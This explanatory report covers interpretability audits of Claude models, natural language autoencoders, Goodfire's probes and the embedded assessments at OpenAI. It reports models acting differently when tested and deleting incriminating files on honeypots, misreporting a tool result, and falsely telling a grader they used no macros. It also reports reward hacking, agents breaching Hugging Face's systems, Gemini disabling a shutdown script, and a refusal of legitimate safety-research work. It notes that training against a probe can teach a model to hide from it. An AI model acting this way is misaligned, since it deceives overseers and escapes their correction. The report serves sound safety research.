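When the auditors suppressed ten random latents instead, the model took no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so an arbitrary disturbance is not enough to cause them. But Anthropic acknowledges that some of the directions might mix awareness of testing with ethical behaviour, or that steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual written deliberation. Evidence from unsteered models was weaker. The auditors took 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the latents predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance.

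Even with the most effective suppression, the model misbehaved less on the honeypots than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained some but not all of the improvement. The finding did not change the release. Anthropic deployed the model under AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it had chosen because of the model's capabilities. The auditors called for more realistic tests and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release.

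### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes reports from outside testers who had run into the same problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment because an early snapshot mentioned being tested so often. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that in its scenarios Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests when the institute asked each model which of two conversations was one, answering correctly 80% of the time compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

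Anthropic's auditors used SAEs for more tasks than before. They monitored latents related to testing on a sample of training transcripts, and one group of these latents was active for a genuine reason in about one of every 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. These transcripts helped identify training exercises that looked artificial, such as a database that nobody had set up or a request to prove a false theorem, which is useful feedback for the people who design the training. However, the model had usually written down its suspicion, so a text search would have found many of the same cases.

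Latents also helped explain why Opus 4.6 refused some requests to help with safety research. In one case, a user wanted to make tests more realistic, and the model replied that this would undermine safety evaluations. The reason made so little sense that the auditors wondered whether it was a false excuse. They found that latents for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's prompt, before the model began its reply, and they found no other latents that suggested concealment, so the model seems to have misread the request.

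The auditors repeated the suppression experiment with four directions. One of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Anthropic suggests that the model may be easier to misuse in real life than in tests, or that looking for signs of a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also look for them in real use. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic rated the risk of serious sabotage as low and released the model under AI Safety Level 3.

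The audit also used a new tool, a language model that describes activations in English. Anthropic called it an activation oracle at the time, and described its training method in May 2026 under the name *natural language autoencoder* (NLA).

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Where an SAE squeezes an activation through a few active latents, an NLA squeezes it through a few paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into a description, and the *reconstructor* turns the description back into an activation. Training takes four steps:

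1. **Collect activations.** The researchers run the original model on ordinary text and record its activation h at one layer, often about two thirds of the way through. They scale every activation to length one.
2. **Warm start.** An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because the model has never received a middle-layer activation where it expects a word. The researchers therefore cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict the next words. They train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
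3. **Describe and rebuild.** The verbaliser writes a description z of h, of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor turns z into an estimate ĥ.
4. **Update both.** The reconstructor learns by ordinary training to make ‖h − ĥ‖² smaller. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because choosing words is not a smooth calculation that ordinary training can adjust. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

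The score is variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. After the warm start it is about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score does not measure whether the descriptions are readable or true. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising, presumably because training had produced a code that only the two copies could decode. To check for hidden codes in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly. The researchers say that the warm start introduces unknown biases, because the verbaliser is first trained to imitate Claude's guesses about how a language model works.

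They also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. For the rhyming couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had studied, the NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to the other words, then steered Opus 4.6 with the difference

v = R(edited description) − R(original description)

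where R is the reconstructor. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time.

That edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made the word more likely. In a second test, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This edit did not name the desired answer, so the result is better evidence that the description had captured what the model was using. The effect is fragile, though, and did not seem to reproduce through the public version of the model.

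### Replies in the wrong language

Early snapshots of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Korean or other languages. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

The NLA's description already mentioned Russian at the word "next", before "vodka" appeared, so "vodka" does not seem to explain the Russian answer. At "sitting", the description suggested broken English translated from Russian. An SAE latent for Russia also activated at "next". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also searched the NLA's descriptions of five transcripts, each with a different language, and found mentions of the eventual language long before the model used it, but few mentions of other foreign languages.

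Training had probably rewarded the model for looking so hard for a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs helped trace another odd behaviour to training data in the same way.

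This is the clearest case in these audits of interpretability helping to find a fault in training, and the training data confirms the explanation. The NLA may not have been necessary, though. The SAE latent gave the same early hint, and an engineer who saw foreign-language replies to English prompts might well have searched the training data for that pattern anyway. The NLA helped by showing that the model was inferring the user's native language, so the engineers knew what kind of fault to look for.

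### A tool result of 492

In another test, the auditors asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 as the tool's result and did not mention the discrepancy. This could be a small lie, and the auditors suspected one because SAE latents related to deception were active in the transcript.

The attribution graph pointed to a more innocent cause. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its answer, it used both numbers, through one latent for numbers ending in 91 and another for numbers ending in 92, but the earlier calculation had more influence.

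The NLA's descriptions fit this account. They mentioned deception only from the point where the model gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy afterwards and had not planned to deceive. Anthropic adds that when the auditors had the model write the user's next message, it wrote things like "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

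The May paper presents the NLA as the source of the explanation in this case and the attribution graph as the check on it, but the February system card reverses these roles. The two methods agree, but by the system card's account the NLA did not find the answer alone. The graph is also better evidence about causes, because an NLA describes what an activation holds at one token and cannot show how the model used it. Opus 4.6 still sometimes misreports tool results, a behaviour that Anthropic lists among its key findings.

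### False claims

NLA outputs often include made-up details. For the rhyming couplet, the output quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller Claude model to split the descriptions into separate claims and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and place little weight on single details.

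The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, so training does not seem to remove the errors. One reason may be that the verbaliser is penalised little for naming the wrong Korean chronicle if the reconstructor still gets close to the right activation. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

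Auditors can easily check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about the model's reasoning, such as that it suspects it is being tested. These are the claims they most want to use. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. A linear probe or an SAE performs a much simpler calculation, which leaves less room for this kind of error.

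### Signs of a test that the model does not mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not see what Opus 4.6 believed about a test, so they checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed when that belief should change. They applied the NLA at 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses, and a second model judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

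Anthropic first compared tests with real use. The share of responses with signs that the model was aware of being tested was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, the share was 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The judge flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's programmers, and both were about designing evaluations.

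They then steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the share rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The share stayed the same or fell on all 11, although some of the falls were within the noise.

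Together, these controls are good evidence that the measure rises and falls with something like awareness of testing, but they do not make it an accurate count. Because a response counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, the measure is sensitive to small errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that there, but other kinds of text may cause more.

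The measure can also underestimate awareness. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. The randomly chosen tokens seldom fell on the remark about testing, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

They did not compare it with simpler methods, though they suggest that asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, or training a linear probe, might also work. When asked, the model may notice clues it had missed the first time, or may not answer honestly. A probe has neither problem and takes far less compute to run, so it remains unclear whether the NLA adds anything for a concept that researchers have already named.

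### Agents with an NLA on the planted model

NLAs should have a larger advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a Claude 3.5 Haiku model in which Anthropic had planted an objective. Earlier auditors had found the objective mainly through the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente's team trained an SAE and an NLA on general text, without the invented documents about reward model biases, and gave both to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

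Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the NLA found the hidden objective in 12 to 15% of runs. Agents without the NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply and found a description that mentioned known reward model biases. Agents with the SAE found latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

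The comparison favours the NLA in one respect. The NLA started as a copy of the planted model, which had been trained on the invented documents, so its weights already contained that knowledge. The SAE was trained from scratch on general text only. The advantage is fair, because an auditor of a real model would also start the NLA from the model itself, but it does not show that the activations an NLA reads contain more than those an SAE reads.

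The researchers also knew which layer to use, because earlier work had found a latent for reward model biases there. The output of an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Auditors of a real model would not have this information and might have to train several NLAs.

When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, search alone did well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA helped agents that had all of the training data, which tended to look in the wrong part of it.

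At a success rate of 12 to 15%, about six out of seven audits fail. Running many agents would help if the runs are independent. With a 13% success rate per run, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 94%, but someone then has to recognise a correct report among the 20. Even with a 15% success rate, a single run that finds nothing would lower the 10% suspicion in the earlier example only to about 8.6%.

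### Later models

Anthropic again combined methods for Claude Mythos Preview, the next model to get a detailed white-box audit. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the model's system card, describes an SAE whose latents include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The auditors used gradients, as in OpenAI's latent attribution, to find which latents had affected the output.

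Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the same audit in which the model was told to complete a task without using macros, which are reusable shortcuts in code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The NLA's descriptions presented this declaration as a way to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing to that effect. Anyone who read the script could see that the declaration was false, but nobody can directly check the motive given in the NLA's descriptions.

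Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than that of earlier models. It kept the same rating for Claude Opus 4.7, in a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. A secondary account, longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, reports that suppressing Opus 4.7's awareness of testing increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, and that Anthropic released the model before fully resolving the question. If this account is right, the most worrying result of this kind so far did not change Anthropic's release decision or its risk rating.

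Awareness of being tested has not gone away. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest, but the company says the trend is worth watching closely.

Outside critics have questioned how much confidence the audits justify. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates awareness of testing. It also argues that the models judging the tests come mostly from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its assumptions. Anthropic has tested for the simplest version of this second problem, favouritism towards Claude's name. According to *Section 4b*, from the same outside summary of the Mythos Preview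 card, that model scored transcripts less than 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when told that Claude had written them. This rules out strong favouritism, but it does not show whether the models share blind spots. That risk is greater for an NLA, because it consists of two copies of the model under study, and Claude models wrote its first training examples and graded its descriptions.

Other developers have published related work. OpenAI's persona study made the same comparison of latents before and after training, but on models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on bad data. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 gives outsiders tools to audit its open models. Neither is an assessment of a model awaiting release.

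### Successor or replacement

Like an SAE, an NLA learns by compressing and reconstructing activations, without being told which concepts to look for. But its users don't have to work out what a latent means from the texts that activate it, the step that has caused SAE users the most trouble. An NLA's descriptions can combine ideas freely, so they don't depend on a dictionary containing a latent for the right concept. NLAs may also recover information that a model does not store as directions, which an SAE would miss.

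NLAs may well replace SAEs for reading a single puzzling transcript, but they are poorly suited to monitoring because they need too much compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. SAEs and probes need little enough compute that Anthropic could run SAE latents over a sample of its training transcripts.

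An NLA is not clearly the best way to get descriptions in words, either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their verbalisers to answer specific questions about activations. These did better than models without such preparation, but a simpler method, in which a model first learns to reproduce the words just before an activation, often matched them with less computing power.

For full reverse-engineering, the NLA's disadvantages outweigh its advantages. Its descriptions don't show how a model combines its representations from one layer to the next, or what algorithm it follows, so researchers still need latents or neurons to trace a circuit. Some information may also be hard to put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even when a mechanistic method can detect it. And an NLA has no dictionary, so no matter how high its reconstruction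 score is, it doesn't provide the list of features that researchers would need to check for enumerative safety.

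## Goodfire, a company built on interpretability

Goodfire, a San Francisco startup, sells interpretability itself, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind study the internals of their own models and pay for the research out of much larger businesses. Goodfire trained the Llama dictionary that AuditBench's agents used, and in November 2026 it agreed to send researchers into OpenAI to examine models during training. Its products show which parts of the research customers can use, and over two years they have come to rely much less on sparse autoencoders.

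### Founders, funding and mission

According to Longterm Wiki, Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024 as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Only McGrath came from AI research. He had led a team at Google DeepMind and co-written a study that extracted new chess concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruitment company that Ho had founded in 2016. Contrary Research reports that they left in 2023 because they had come to consider AI risk the most critical problem to work on. Balsam had also found it hard to build products with black-box models.

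Goodfire raised a seed round of about $7 million in August 2024. Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in April 2025, a month after Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of their SAE research. Anthropic took part in that round, its first direct investment in another startup. It invested $1 million, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that draws on reporting by The Information. In February 2026 B Capital led a $150 million round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion.

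*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's announcement of its 2026 funding round, describes the company's mission as being able to fix models when they go wrong and "to specify exactly how AI behaves, with precision", including in new contexts. The first goal is less demanding than the original programme, because enumerative safety requires finding every feature, whereas repairing one fault requires finding only the parts that cause it. Goodfire can therefore sell repairs long before anyone has a complete list of features. The second goal is about as demanding as enumerative safety, since nobody can specify exactly how a model will behave in untried situations without knowing about every part that might become active in them.

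### Ember and the sale of latents

Goodfire's first product, Ember, was a direct application of the SAE research. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire trained SAEs on activations from Llama 3.3 70B. In December 2024 it made Ember available to customers online. Customers could turn a latent up or down to change the model's answers, or use latents as inputs to a classifier, without running the model or training an SAE themselves. In January 2025 Goodfire also released its SAEs for two Llama models for anyone to download.

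In one demonstration, Goodfire sorted financial texts by sentiment with a decision tree, a classifier that applies a short series of yes-or-no tests. The tree used three latents, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and was right 75% of the time. Its advantage is that anyone can see why it gave a particular answer. Its accuracy is harder to judge without a comparison. If 60% of the texts were neutral, for example, a program that always answered "neutral" would be right 60% of the time. Goodfire suggested that such classifiers might be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning, and might generalise better than fine-tuned models. Kantamneni and colleagues later made a harder comparison, testing SAE classifiers against ordinary probes on 113 tasks, and found no overall advantage.

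AuditBench comes closest to an outside check on Goodfire's dictionaries. Goodfire had proposed auditing as an early use for steering with latents, and worked on it with Haize Labs, a company that looks for weaknesses in models. In AuditBench, the SAE tool built on Goodfire's dictionary helped agents little on average, although it helped a lot with one of the planted behaviours.

Goodfire has since applied the same methods to much larger models. In an interview with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, its staff steered Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters. They found latents with SAEs, had a language model label them, and strengthened one for Gen Z slang at several layers, while Kimi K2 still used its tools correctly. This shows that the engineering works at that size, but not that customers should use it for slang, which they can get by prompting. On AxBench, prompting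 also steered better than any method that edits activations.

The case for SAEs is stronger in biology, where users cannot simply ask the model. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, trained a model called Evo 2 on DNA sequences from many species. Goodfire's researchers trained an SAE on one of its layers and reported latents that match structures biologists had already mapped, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Biologists can check the latents' labels against these maps, much as Bricken and colleagues could check their Arabic latent against the characters in the text. If a latent matches nothing on the maps, it takes laboratory work to tell whether it is a discovery or an error.

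### The move to probes

The Japanese company Rakuten uses Goodfire's work to detect personal data, such as names and addresses, in a live product. The detector must classify individual tokens in English and Japanese. Goodfire called it an SAE probe, meaning a classifier that takes SAE latents as input instead of raw activations. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Web Directions' outline of the same podcast, presents the Rakuten case alongside a discussion of detection tasks on which SAEs had performed worse than probes on raw activations. Several research groups had already found this pattern for known targets.

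Probes appeal to customers because they use activations that a language model computes anyway, so they add almost nothing to the cost of running it. Having a second model of similar size read everything the first one writes would roughly double the cost. However, a probe may fail on text unlike its training data, which for Rakuten might mean a new language or an unfamiliar address format.

Goodfire then also began using probes during training. To reduce hallucinations, it trained a probe to recognise them, used the probe to steer the model while it ran, and rewarded the model in further training when the probe found fewer. Goodfire says this halved hallucinations. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* calls the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards.

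A model rewarded for satisfying a detector can learn to fool it. OpenAI had seen this happen when it trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning, and the model learned to hide its cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and the probe flags 15 of those. After training, the probe flags five. The model may now make only about seven false claims, or it may still make 20 but represent them differently, so that the probe misses more. Only a fact-check that does not use the probe can tell these cases apart. One precaution is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations training cannot alter, although the trained model might still learn wordings that the probe misses. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Balsam and McGrath agreed that researchers should be paranoid about this problem and described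 such training methods as immature.

In September 2026 the company turned to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Leon Bergen, Usha Bhalla and their colleagues report a clear internal signal that accompanies such cheating, and probes that detect it quickly enough to use while a model is working. The paper opens with the example of OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face's systems in July while trying to work out how to cheat on a test.

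The title's claim is stronger than a probe alone can support. If a probe predicts cheating, the activations contain something correlated with cheating, but that could be a representation of cheating or of a task that looks impossible. Testing the probe on honest attempts at impossible tasks would distinguish the two.

Monitoring is also difficult because the behavior it targets is rare. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 sessions, suppose 1% involve cheating, and a probe catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 585 sessions, only 90 of which involve cheating. Those flags would be a poor basis for punishing a model or a user, but a very good way to choose which sessions a slower and more expensive model should read.

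### A biomarker, a data debugger and a research agent

Goodfire's boldest scientific claim is that it identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on epigenetic data, which record chemical marks on DNA. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large model. It announced the result alongside its funding, but did not say in that post whether the finding came from an SAE, a probe or another tool.

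Doctors can test a biomarker without trusting any of these tools, by measuring it in new patients and checking whether it distinguishes those with the disease from those without. If it does, it is useful however Goodfire found it. Determining whether interpretability was necessary to find it would require a comparison with ordinary statistics on the same data.

The study with Ai2, the institute that develops the open Olmo models, deals with a more familiar problem, the unintended effects of *preference training*. In this step, which often comes last in building a chatbot, the model sees pairs of answers and learns to produce the preferred kind. According to Ai2, preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire developed a method called predictive data debugging to forecast, before the full training run, which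 behaviours a set of pairs will strengthen or suppress. It then tested whether the method could trace the increase in harmful compliance to its source and reveal other changes that nobody had thought to look for.

A simple version of such a forecast would compare the preferred answers in the data with the rejected ones. If the preferred answers are friendlier on average, training will probably make the model friendlier, and a researcher can find the pairs that contribute most to the difference. A latent or a direction may help to find these pairs, but people can read the suspect examples themselves instead of relying on its label. Ai2 publishes Olmo's data and training code, so outsiders can repeat the work, which they cannot do for most commercial models.

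Knowing the cause of the fault did not lead to a clean repair, at least with the two methods Balsam compares in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. One removes the offending pairs, and the other keeps them but changes the reward so that training stops favouring the unwanted behaviour. They worked about equally well and did about the same amount of damage to other behaviour. Balsam says that Goodfire has since repeated the study on much larger open models.

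The company now sells many of its methods together in Silico, a research agent that costs $1,000 a month. A customer describes a goal, and Silico plans the experiments, runs them on the customer's own model and returns results for the customer to inspect. It can use probes, SAEs, causal analysis and data attribution. The SAE, which was the product in Ember, is now one of several tools that a language model can choose from. As in AuditBench, the quality of the results will depend as much on the agent as on the methods it can call.

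### The claim that neurons are already legible

In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata questioned the reason for building SAEs. He had helped write *Zoom In*, the essay that named superposition, but he now argues that the field, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition.

His example is a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* recounts how he reinterprets it as a detector of pointy objects. The neuron also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A label as broad as "pointy objects" could fit anything, so the cases where the neuron doesn't respond matter as much as the ones where it does.

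He then went back to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, at OpenAI, he had interpreted 1.7% of them. Using current AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, his preliminary estimate is that about 90% of *neuron poles* do, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range.

The 70% figure depends more on what counts as one main meaning than on which neurons were sampled. Cammarata allows a neuron small offshoots around its central concept, while chance in a sample of 500 would typically move the figure by about two points. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, regards the work as solid and important but warns that 1.7% and 90% do not measure the same thing, and that the excitement went well beyond what the result justified. Some people at OpenAI compared the essay to great moments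 in scientific history, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine.

If Cammarata is right, SAEs are much less necessary in the layers that have neurons. Researchers could interpret the neurons directly, as Arora and colleagues did when they traced circuits in Llama, but they would still need another method for the residual stream.

Even 90% falls far short of the original goal. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does will ever guarantee a complete picture. He gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that also takes part in a plan to seize power whenever a neuron for socks is active at the same time. Labeling both neurons correctly would not reveal the plan. Goodfire also pursues more ambitious research, including parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations.

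### Inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named the first four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Goodfire; Apollo Research; METR, which measures what AI agents can do and how they fail; and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI that week, and that the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

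The assessors' own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, show that the terms differ a good deal, as does thezvi's longer account, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
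| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; it cannot publish results about internal-only models |

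Critics say that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that each assessor has a very narrow scope and that none can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the attack and later lost his job there, called the September pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

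OpenAI replies that such assessments have no set standards yet and that it expects to deepen them over time. It adds that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list. thezvi welcomes the programme as a first step, but notes that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

These limits affect Goodfire less than the others, because analysing the activations of a training run doesn't require access to Slack. But Goodfire's role is also the least like an audit, since it looks for faults on behalf of the model's developers, who decide what to do about them. To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work could still be the best test so far of whether interpretability finds natural faults, rather than those planted in auditing games. Goodfire would have to publish the faults it missed as well as those it found,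 and say which of them OpenAI's ordinary monitoring had already caught. It has promised to publish some of its findings as the work goes on.

Goodfire's independence is also harder to establish because OpenAI had recently tried to buy it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to IT之家, a senior OpenAI manager proposed paying more than $5 billion, over four times the February valuation, or some other commercial arrangement. They did not agree on a sale, and Goodfire's management thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers. That plan gives Goodfire good reason not to embarrass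 a large customer, but it also has a reputation to protect with its other customers. The rules OpenAI published include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

### What the money shows

Other companies and nonprofits work in the same area, though none has had as much attention as Goodfire. Guide Labs trains language models that are meant to be interpretable from the start. Martian uses research on model internals to help decide which model should handle a customer's request. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia. Transluce and Apollo Research offer tools for monitoring AI agents alongside their assessments.

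Investment on this scale shows that some well-informed people expect interpretability to be valuable, but it is weak evidence that the methods already work. An investor who thought a company had a 10% chance of becoming worth $12.5 billion and a 90% chance of failing would break even on average by buying in at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic's investment is even weaker evidence of its confidence, since its $1 million was 2% of the round.

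OpenAI's interest is a little more informative, because the company has its own interpretability team and could judge the work. But it was bidding during a crisis, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, the part of Goodfire's work that other researchers were still arguing about.

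A customer who keeps paying for a tool is better evidence, because the customer can compare it with the alternatives on its own data. Rakuten's detector is the clearest example among Goodfire's products. It is evidence for a classifier that looks for personal data, a target Rakuten could name in advance. Customers don't need a complete list of a model's features to get such a classifier, and Goodfire does not offer one.

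## Google DeepMind's change of course and the case for staying ambitious

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions about full reverse-engineering from much the same evidence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), published on 1 December, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up that goal. The team now works on whatever problems it thinks most need solving before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao, who had trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, was giving his personal opinion rather than speaking for OpenAI's interpretability team.

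### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The DeepMind team wants to make future models safe, but nobody can experiment on those yet, so it picks a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that should improve if the work is on the right track. If the long-term aim is to stop models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model that shows it. A good proxy task is one where success would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the aim.

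Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing directions related to testing brought out some misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. They say the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. In 2024 they would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. They admit that the direction might also represent some concept of misbehaviour, which would make the result misleading, but they doubt it.

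They also advise researchers to try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. They did this when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. While solving a series of maths problems, the model learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the user had asked it to allow the shutdown, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they investigated no further. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this change, so confusion may not explain every case.

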